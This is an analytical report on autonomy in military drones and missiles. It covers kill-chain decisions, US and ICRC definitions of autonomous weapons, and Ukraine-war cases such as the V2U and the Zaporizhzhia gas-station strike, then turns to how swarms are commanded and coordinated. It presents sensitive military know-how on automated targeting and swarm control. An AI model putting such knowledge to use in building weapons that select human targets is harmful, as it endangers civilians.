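# Shared decisions in military robot swarms, expert systems in targeting, and the decisions that must stay with people

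## Remote control, automation and autonomy in weapons

Military robots are machines that sense, move or fight without a person on board. They include flying drones, ground vehicles, uncrewed boats and fixed sentry guns. Most armed ones still depend on people elsewhere to steer them, aim them or approve their shots. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the Washington research institute CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

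Armed forces want machines to take over more of the work of operating weapons, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone and missiles can arrive faster than a gunner can react. Two technologies are especially relevant. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions to carry out a common task. An expert system is software that draws conclusions from the facts it receives, using if-then rules that its makers obtained from human experts. How much either could properly decide in an attack depends on which decisions the attack involves, and people who argue about "autonomous weapons" often have quite different weapons in mind.

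### An attack as a chain of decisions

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where the target is), track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference guide for soldiers, lists the steps and gives their nickname, the "kill chain". The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted in *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

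The word "target" in that list covers both whether to attack and what to attack with. The chain below separates these choices because a machine might reasonably make one and not the other. A person or a machine can carry out each step in the chain.

| Link | A person does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An operator watches a video feed | Software picks out a moving object on radar |
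| Identify | An analyst recognises a type of vehicle | Software matches a shape or heat pattern to a stored profile |
| Decide to attack | A commander weighs the case and gives an order | The weapon fires once preset conditions hold |
| Assign a weapon | A staff officer picks an aircraft | Software pairs targets with available weapons |
| Strike | A pilot steers and fires | A munition homes in by itself |
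| Assess | An analyst reviews footage | A sensor registers whether the incoming missile is still flying |

Small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, depend on people for nearly every task. CSIS counts three to six people per drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, is close to the opposite. According to the Navy's description, which Human Rights Watch (2012) quoted in a report calling for a ban on "killer robots", the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Once the crew has switched it on, their main remaining role is to stop it if necessary.

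Most weapons mix the two, and some links have more serious consequences than others. A machine uses force when it attacks a truck, but only produces information when it finds one. The links also depend on each other, so a person who decides to attack based on a machine's identification acts on any mistake the machine made.

### Teleoperation, automation and autonomy

In teleoperation, a person steers a machine and triggers its actions from a distance over a live link. CSIS notes that when jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of today's uncrewed systems drift off course or fall out of the sky. The term describes how people control a vehicle, not its weapon, so a boat steered from shore would still be teleoperated even if a gun on its deck picked its own targets.

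Writers use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" less consistently. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch cites, calls a robot automatic if it runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting cars in a factory. He calls it autonomous if it works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors pick up. A program still controls such a robot, and the definition doesn't require it to have intelligence or a will.

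Other people reserve "autonomous" for the most complex machines. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, both analysts of military technology, described a common scale of complexity in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). The simplest devices on it are automatic ones with a simple mechanical response, such as toasters and trip wires. Automated systems, such as programmable thermostats, follow more elaborate rules. Some writers then keep "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour just by inspecting the code. Scharre and Horowitz conceded that the scale has no clear boundaries.

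They proposed to stop looking for a single scale. They defined autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, and wrote that such a machine can vary in three independent ways: its relationship to the person in charge, its complexity, and the task it performs. The task matters because a mine and a toaster both use a simple mechanical switch and work without a person once someone has set them, but only the mine kills people. They therefore considered it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task, which seems right. Whether a drone is autonomous, for example, depends on which link in the chain is meant.

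### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known vocabulary describes the relationship between person and machine. In Human Rights Watch's 2012 version, a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. It has a human out of the loop if it does both without any human input or interaction.

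The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is unclear, because the usefulness of an override depends on how much time and information the operator has. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, said the operator of the land-based Phalanx had half a second to overrule the machine. To account for this, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz drew the line at whether people can intervene at all.

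Terms such as "human in the loop" also do not specify which step the human performs. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reporters who later read it wrote in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV, 2026) that it describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Whether that is reassuring depends on which decisions count as critical, since the phrase could cover approving each strike or approving a whole mission.

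### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, gives one of the two definitions that dominate the debate. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it, which surprises people who take "autonomous" to mean unsupervised.

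The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

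Even this careful wording becomes unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for the separate tanks. The operator did select those tanks, in a sense, but a person or machine must now identify them again.

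The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same wording. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor information triggers a strike based on a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

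The two approaches differ on landmines. Someone lays a mine and leaves, and weight or contact later sets it off, whoever the victim may be. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though it describes them as "unsophisticated" in the 2025 version of its paper. The US directive lists mines among its exclusions, which Scharre (2023) reproduced with a commentary in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The exclusion is a choice about the directive's scope, and the US definition on its own might well fit a mine.

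The Department of Defense and the ICRC differ more substantively over homing munitions that acquire their target only after launch. The Department treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will encounter only targets an operator selected, so the classification depends on what the operator intended and how the crew fired. The ICRC's approach gives more weight to what triggers the strike. "Locking on" to a target that a person defined beforehand does not make a weapon autonomous, but a munition that strikes whatever matches its profile looks much more like an autonomous weapon.

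The verb "select" is part of the trouble. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, objected that nobody knows whether it means more than "detect". The US glossary now defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. This helps only a little, because a sensor match and a considered choice could both count as identification.

Some critics consider the definitions too broad, while others worry that they are read too narrowly. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls the usual wording overly broad because it puts decades-old missile defences in the same class as the Terminator. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that a definition covering wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. CSIS says people read the US definition as if it were about drones and munitions, when software that merges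 sensor feeds and assigns targets may soon do the selecting. It wants that software to count as an autonomous weapon too. The ICRC's paper excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank options for a person.

The broad reading is more defensible than its critics allow, because it groups weapons by what their users cannot know when activating them. An old mine and a new drone can be alike in that respect. The reading does no harm as long as nobody assumes that a weapon is unlawful because it is autonomous. The US wording may change soon, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

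### Krishnan's three kinds, and weak autonomy

These weapons can also be sorted by how their targets are chosen. Armin Krishnan, a security studies scholar whose book *Killer Robots* (2009) dealt with the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons, sorted them this way in an essay for E-International Relations.

Krishnan begins with attacks on a predetermined target. A cruise missile is autonomous only in following a programmed course to a place that people picked. Krishnan also includes a hypothetical tiny drone that searches for one named individual by facial recognition. The drone fits this category poorly because, although people have chosen the victim, the machine has to make the identification and can get the wrong person.

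Under rule-based autonomy, people give the machine parameters and it attacks whatever fits them. The parameters might limit it to objects with very specific characteristics, in one area, under precise circumstances. Krishnan thinks such a machine could conform to the laws of war if its makers built in the right safeguards. But it cannot adapt to a situation that its rules do not cover, and an opponent who works out the rules can exploit them.

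Krishnan reserves "true autonomy" for self-learning machines, which improve by trial and error and may develop in ways their engineers did not anticipate. Krishnan doubts that any military would want such machines, because they would be very hard to control.

Much current software falls between the last two. An image recogniser learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules, but its makers can stop it learning before anyone uses it in the field. The ICRC singles out machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, because it can prevent users from understanding or predicting what the weapon will do.

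The official definitions place the threshold for autonomous weapons at a slightly unexpected point in Krishnan's scheme. For both the Pentagon and the ICRC, a cruise missile flying to a fixed target is not an autonomous weapon, but a rule-based weapon that picks its own targets within an area generally is. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous while being much simpler than the self-learning machines that cause the most alarm.

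"Weak" and "strong" autonomy are looser terms that echo the old contrast between weak and strong AI. Neither the US glossary nor the ICRC's definition contains them, and Krishnan's essay has a term for true autonomy but none for anything below it. In this report, weak autonomy means that a machine carries out set functions by fixed rules or trained recognition, within limits people chose, and sets no aims of its own. Strong autonomy would mean that a machine forms or revises its own aims. Weakly autonomous weapons can still be dangerous. A landmine is about as weakly autonomous as a device can be, but it explodes without anyone's approval.

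### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to a weapon whatever it is called. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means that minimize incidental harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes the treaty wording from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and stresses that these rules permit some attacks in which the attacker knows civilians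 will die.

The duties apply to people. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they answer for the result. They can make that judgement while looking at the target if the weapon is teleoperated, but with an autonomous weapon they must make it before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out anywhere in its area of operation for as long as it stays active.

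## Weapons that fall between remote control and full autonomy

In gray-area autonomy, people decide part of the choice of target and the machine decides the rest, so observers disagree on what to call the weapon. Most of the recent examples come from the war in Ukraine, where jamming has led both armies to put more software on their drones. The table orders six cases by how much the machine decided. The "aim point" is the exact spot the weapon tries to hit.

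| Case | Kind of target | Area | Individual target | Aim point | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flown by hand | Person | Person | Person | Person | The attack usually fails |
| Ukrainian strike on a probable tank, November 2025 | Person | Person | Person | Person, then software holds it | The drone finishes the attack |
| Gas station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People | People | People chose the station | Software | Apparently no link to lose |
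| Harpy | People | People | Machine | Machine | The weapon needs no link |
| ALMA test, early 2026 | People | People | Software | Software | Not tested |
| V2U, late 2025 version | People, through training | Presumably people | Software | Software | No link to lose |

The quality of the evidence behind these entries varies widely. An engineer who examines a wrecked drone can work out what it was able to do, but not always what it did. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their weapons can do in order to sell them, and governments at war may want to exaggerate the enemy's machines and keep quiet about their own. Several of the cases involve loitering munitions, which circle while looking for a target and then crash into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) criticized governments and manufacturers for often being vague about what these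 weapons can do and whether anyone has used their unsupervised modes in combat.

### Flown by hand, finished by software

In May 2026 a Ukrainian reconnaissance pilot who goes by "Kvita" joined the opposing side in Aurora 26, an exercise on the Swedish island of Gotland. Kvita's drone found and tracked a Leopard 2 tank that had barely begun to move. The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* describes how piloted drones beat the NATO troops. When a pilot flies an attack drone the same way, the pilot and the pilot's commanders, not the drone, choose the kind of target, the place, the vehicle and the spot to hit.

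In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), "Mex", a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away in November 2025. He said the strike would have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. According to Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame who discussed the strike in Salon, the drone guided itself only in the final stages, after the operator had selected the target and something had disrupted the link. The published story rests mainly on the pilot's recollection.

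CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a simple version of this software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target on the screen, and the drone then follows it by its contrast and movement, correcting its own course and continuing if the link drops. The drone doesn't classify what it is following, so it can't correct an operator who has mistaken a tractor for a tank. If a vehicle's crew climbs out and surrenders after the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

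*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls this "last mile" autonomy and describes two kinds of weapon, those in which software makes the final selection within very specific limits set by operators, and those in which software takes over only when communications fail. According to the paper, many of these weapons are not properly autonomous. The drone in the Ukrainian strike would also count as semi-autonomous under the US directive.

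People have often claimed more than this for such drones. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way into Ukraine's* examined two early videos of supposedly automated strikes by small Ukrainian drones and judged the claims overblown. An autopilot may simply have held the course after the link weakened. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero credited its Lancet munition with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, which seemed to suggest that software was doing much of the steering. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. A skilled pilot and good homing software evidently look much alike on video, so footage alone is weak evidence of autonomy.

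### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, calls the drone fully autonomous but describes more limited autonomy. It says an operator probably programmed the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a gas station, where the software then picked an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

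The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to Meduza, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its onboard computer was not encrypted, so the experts could look at stored images of the terrain and code that they said showed which kinds of target it would attack. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

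A missing antenna does not prove that a drone was choosing its own targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could just be flying a programmed route. The case for autonomous targeting depends mostly on the code. Nvidia, the chipmaker, confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its product, but only the Ukrainian experts are reported to have read what was on them. According to the Polish newspaper, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* omits that condition.

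Even if the findings hold up, the software's share of the decision was small. People had chosen gas stations as a kind of target well before this drone arrived. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian forces destroyed more than 150 of them in three months, using a different type of drone. People also chose this particular station. The software apparently chose the propane tanks, but according to The Insider, the drone could not get around a building near the station and blew up there. A better drone would have hit the propane, which might well have been worse.

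McAuliffe calls the strike a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's. Whether the drone counts as autonomous under the US directive depends on whether the target was the station, which an operator selected before the drone refined the aim, or the tank, which the software selected. The ICRC's definition fits the drone more easily, because a match between the camera image and a stored profile triggered the strike.

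### Weapons that search for a target

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, decides more by itself than the Zaporizhzhia drone did, but has caused much less alarm. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until it detects the kind of radar signal it was built to attack, then dives at the source. People choose the area and the kind of target, but the Harpy selects the individual radar. It needs no link to an operator, so jamming communications does not stop it.

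The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. *Stop Saying "AI"* cites anti-radar weapons, along with some anti-tank and anti-ship missiles, as proof that autonomous target selection is not new. People probably worry less about the Harpy because few things besides an air-defence radar transmit like one. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar, so the crew has to consider that before launch. Designers have sometimes added human control to a weapon that worked without it. The Harop, a later weapon related to the Harpy, has a camera and an operator who can direct the attack.

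In a Swedish test in early 2026, software selected a drone's target. The test was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors that uses targeting software from the startup Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes how the drone searched for targets, located them, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, then flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by as a safeguard.

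People had set the drone's limits. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map people had drawn and that the standby pilot never had to step in. Within those limits, the software had to prefer one target over others, which a weapon that dives at any matching signal need not do. How much the software decided depends on where its ranking of targets came from. If an officer had listed vehicle types in order of importance, the software applied that officer's priorities. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* attributes the choice to "mission requirements and real-time environmental data", so the ranking could have come from almost any mixture of the two.

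The test only partly supports the company's claim that the drone can also manage without continuous radio links. According to Tom's Hardware, the mission did not need communication, but Amir reports that the link stayed up throughout, so the test did not show what the drone would do if it lost the link. Scaleout deliberately cut a connection in a separate demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, but that involved surveillance software on a ground computer and no weapon. BAE's own announcement left out the strike. No army has ordered the system or used it in combat so far.

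A vehicle on a test range is also easy to identify. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), machines are generally more reliable at identifying platforms, such as vehicles, than at judging whether a person is a combatant. Success against an engineering vehicle therefore gives little reason to expect success in a street with people in it.

### The V2U

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is probably the best candidate for a weapon that has searched for and chosen its own targets by sight in war. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence officially described the drone's key feature as an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

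Wreckage supports part of the claim. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, and an operator could fly them by hand. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. Once such a drone takes off, nobody can approve, redirect or cancel its attack. The missing modem alone does not prove that the drone chooses targets, for the same reason as in Zaporizhzhia, but CSIS also describes onboard image-recognition software that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems a fair reading.

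The most disturbing account of a V2U attack is less well supported. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays it from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered drones. He reported that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. The drones apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, gathered in a circle and then dived. Each had distinct colours painted on its wings, which Beskrestnov thinks helped the drones identify one another and keep formation.

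CSIS takes this as a sign of group decision-making, but says it cannot confirm its inference that the drones coordinate by wing colour. The intelligence directorate did not address whether the drones coordinate at all. The attack also came in May, when V2Us apparently still carried modems, so a person might have been watching or even steering. The evidence for V2Us without a communications link comes from a version that Ukraine recovered about five months after the attack.

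It is also unclear what mistake, if any, the drones made in Velykyi Burluk. The Long War Journal article offers two explanations, both of which assume that the targets really were civilian and that software picked them. Either the software could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its makers had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and a person would have decided in advance to treat civilian cars in general as targets.

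Even the latest V2U is only weakly autonomous, since it sets no aims of its own.

### How many drones can do this

Nobody has a reliable count of the drones with AI functions for recognising targets, navigating or guiding themselves, but McAuliffe writes that they appear to be only a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed.

The available figures roughly fit that. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, and Beskrestnov estimated in May of that year that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day. At those rates, the two models would total around 40,000 drones a year, or about one percent of the several million that Reuters says are produced annually. However, the figures come from different months and leave out other models with similar software.

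Homing on a locked target is no longer experimental, even if only a small share of drones do it. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI functions. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used one in Crimea with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described an earlier test in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their link and then found and struck targets by themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially does not field such systems.

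### Why planners expect more of it, and why pilots remain

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give remotely controlled drones some autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Success is loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Manufacturers give higher figures. Lorenz Meier, the head of the drone software company Auterion, told The Decoder that its AI-guided drones had hit every target in their first deployments in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40 percent for hand-flown drones that lost their link, though he did not expect that rate to last.

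People are scarce as well. Each small drone needs a whole crew, and flying one through jamming takes skill. The same CSIS study found that autonomous navigation lets less skilled operators use drones effectively. Auterion wants one operator to direct several drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes a test in which one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their strikes, and the drones then flew to three separate targets. Meier, whose company sells the alternative, declared the "one-pilot, one-drone model" obsolete.

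The third reason is speed. When a reconnaissance drone finds something for a Lancet to attack, it sends video to a ground station, where people select the target and pass the coordinates and images to the munition. Each handover takes time, during which a vehicle may drive off. A drone that searches and strikes by itself avoids the handovers. Onboard guidance also helps against moving targets in the last part of the flight, according to McAuliffe.

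These pressures call for different amounts of autonomy. To overcome jamming near the target, a drone only has to keep tracking what a person has already picked. The shortage of operators is a stronger reason to let software choose the target, because one person cannot lock targets by hand for dozens of drones at once. The demand for speed also favors letting software choose, since a human check takes time even when the link works.

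Others think that remote control will last because it works and soldiers trust it. The Ukrainian pilots on Gotland won despite jamming, and without the fibre-optic drones they had brought. Those drones trail a cable that carries the pilot's commands, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes them as the best way so far to avoid jamming entirely. The cable adds weight and limits endurance, but it keeps a person in charge until impact. Russia has also improved some of its control links. The newest reconnaissance Molniya reportedly uses satellite communications, though Russia is also testing autonomy on other drones in the same family over Zaporizhzhia.

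Some people who build the software also make modest claims about its autonomy. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" says that current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, and that a full "killer robot" does not yet exist. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that AI-equipped drones still needed people for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with an operator. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered a few months later suggest that the point about communication is out of date.

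The point about judgement has held up better. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, warned in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone with no outside link can base a strike only on the data it carries, which is a problem when the battlefield is changing quickly. If friendly troops move into a village after launch, nobody can update the drone, whereas a pilot could be warned by radio.

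The sceptics seem to be right about software choosing targets but wrong about it steering the last stretch of flight. Software already steers thousands of drones through that stretch, and neither army is likely to give that up while jamming continues. The evidence that software can be trusted to choose targets is much weaker, and most of it comes from the software's developers or from test ranges.

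### Which decisions did it make?

"Is it autonomous?" is a poor question to ask about these weapons. The Harpy and the late V2U are both autonomous, but the Harpy looks for a distinctive radar signal and the late V2U apparently looks for vehicles and human activity, so they pose very different dangers to people at a market. Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous depends on the definition used, but the definition doesn't change what happened there or who sent the drone to a gas station.

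It is more useful to ask which decisions the machine made and to look for evidence about each separately. A missing antenna is evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the attack. Code and training images can show what kinds of object the software would accept as a target. Neither is likely to establish who chose the area, and investigators would need the mission plan or the orders for that. Much of the confusion over the V2U comes from treating evidence about the radio link as evidence about the choice of target.

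Some purposes do require a yes-or-no definition. A treaty has to say which weapons it covers, and a military review process needs a rule for which weapons to review. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* suggests keeping the detail by fitting definitions to their purpose and picking out particular elements, such as the ability to operate in a swarm, when a debate concerns them.

Asking about each decision separately also makes it easier to find the people responsible. In Zaporizhzhia, people decided that gas stations were worth attacking, chose this one, and trained software to look for propane tanks. They seem to have left only the last step, picking an object at the station, to the drone.

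## What makes a group of robots a swarm, and what swarms have done

When several drones take part in one attack, someone or something has to decide what each one does. A planner can assign the tasks before take-off, an operator can assign them in flight, or the drones can divide them among themselves. Manufacturers and journalists call all three arrangements swarms, although the decisions left to the drones differ greatly.

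Several robots form a swarm when they coordinate towards a common task. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 research brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a similar working definition but notes that no agreed definition exists. Two robots are enough, provided they exchange information, whether by radio or by watching one another, and act on it. Some roboticists reserve the term for robots that respond only to their own surroundings and nearest neighbours, which would exclude much of what armed forces call a swarm.

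A rough test of whether a group is a swarm is whether the other robots adjust when one of them fails or finds something. Fifty drones with fifty pilots don't qualify, because any adjustment happens between the pilots. Large numbers don't prove that a group is a swarm either. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes on March 13, 2026 with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, adds only that swarms "may have played a role".

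In a pre-programmed light show, a computer works out every drone's path before take-off, and a drone that fails just leaves a dark spot in the picture. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that grew out of a light-show business, says its software adjusts paths in real time so that one operator can fly thousands of drones without collisions, and it sells this as swarm coordination. Avoiding collisions is a kind of coordination, but drones that do only this have no shared job to divide up.

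Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, is harder to classify. Crews can fire it in salvos, with each missile assigned a target in order of priority. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest level of swarming, because the missiles don't all go for the same tank. But a missile with a fixed place in the queue can avoid the others' targets without receiving any information from them. Unless the second missile changes its target when the first one misses, the salvo is following a plan that people set in advance. The Straits Times says the coloured wings on V2U drones mark a similar queue, but one in which a drone takes over if it sees the one ahead miss. That would make the V2Us a swarm, though CSIS could not confirm what the colours are for.

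In a statement from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, a British army brigadier defines true swarms from the operator's perspective, as groups of robots "that are commanded as collaborative groups". This definition depends mostly on the word "collaborative", because an operator could also give a single order to eight drones that then don't coordinate with one another.

### Command, control and coordination

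*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), the longer study behind the UNIDIR brief, divides running a swarm into three layers. Command is what people tell the swarm to do, control is how orders and tasks reach the individual robots, and coordination is how the robots then divide the work among themselves. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than in military doctrine, where it includes a commander's authority to make sure subordinates carry out orders.

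Suppose a mountain-rescue team is using eight drones to look for a walker missing on a moor. At the command layer, the team leader could send each drone to a map reference or give one high-level order to search the moor for anything warm. If the drones carry a library of ready-made behaviours, the leader could pick one, such as flying in parallel strips. The leader can also set limits, such as forbidding drones to cross the main road or stay out longer than 40 minutes. People can see everything at this layer because they wrote it, and they can change it as long as the radio link works. A high-level order is easier to give, but the leader knows less about what will happen. For example, an order to search the moor doesn't specify which drone will look in the gully, or when.

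UNIDIR describes four ways of distributing the order. Under centralized control, the order goes to one robot, which assigns a task to each of the others. This suits a supervisor, who can see in one list where every drone is supposed to go and can change the search by editing the list. But the search depends on that one robot. Since the others don't interact directly, a centralized group barely fits the definition of a swarm.

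Under hierarchical control, the order goes to several leaders. One might take four drones to the north of the moor while another takes the rest to the south. The rescuers can see and change what each squad is doing, but they may not know how a squad has divided its half of the moor.

Ensemble-level control uses no leaders. The team broadcasts the order to all eight drones, and each decides how to carry it out. The rescuers can change the order for the whole group but cannot redirect a single drone, and they can see where each drone is searching only if the drones report it. In behavioural control, the operator tells the drones which program in their libraries to run. The operator can see which program is running and switch to another, but programmers decided what each program does long before the walker went missing.

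The drones must then coordinate, and one way is the leader-follower method, in which one drone leads and the others follow its path or accept tasks from it. A person can therefore steer the group by watching and redirecting the leader, but if the leader goes the wrong way, the others do too.

A utility function scores each possible action by its expected benefits minus its drawbacks, and the drone chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose the score for searching a patch of ground is 100 times the chance that the walker is there, minus *w* times the percentage of the drone's battery that the trip would use. A nearby patch has a 10 percent chance and would use 5 percent of the battery, while a distant patch has a 30 percent chance and would use 20 percent. With *w* set to 1, the nearby patch scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the distant one 30 − 20 = 10, so the drone makes the longer trip. With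 *w* set to 2, the scores are 0 and −10, so it searches the nearby patch. The drones coordinate by lowering the chance for any patch that another drone has already searched. Rescuers can read *w* and change it to shift the behaviour of all eight drones at once, but they need to do some arithmetic to predict how.

Robots using consensus algorithms exchange messages until they agree on one answer, through voting or auctions. People can follow the process if the robots send them the votes or bids, and can require the group to wait for approval before acting on the result.

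The last method is emergence, in which the group's behaviour arises from each robot's reactions to the others. UNIDIR compares it to a jazz ensemble. Each of the eight rescue drones might move away from its nearest neighbours and towards ground that no drone has covered, and together they would spread out over the moor. The rescuers could watch the pattern form on a map, but they would have no plan, bid or vote to inspect. To change the pattern, they would have to change the rule, move the boundaries or call all the drones back. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting group behaviour from individual rules, so changing the rule may not have the effect the rescuers want.

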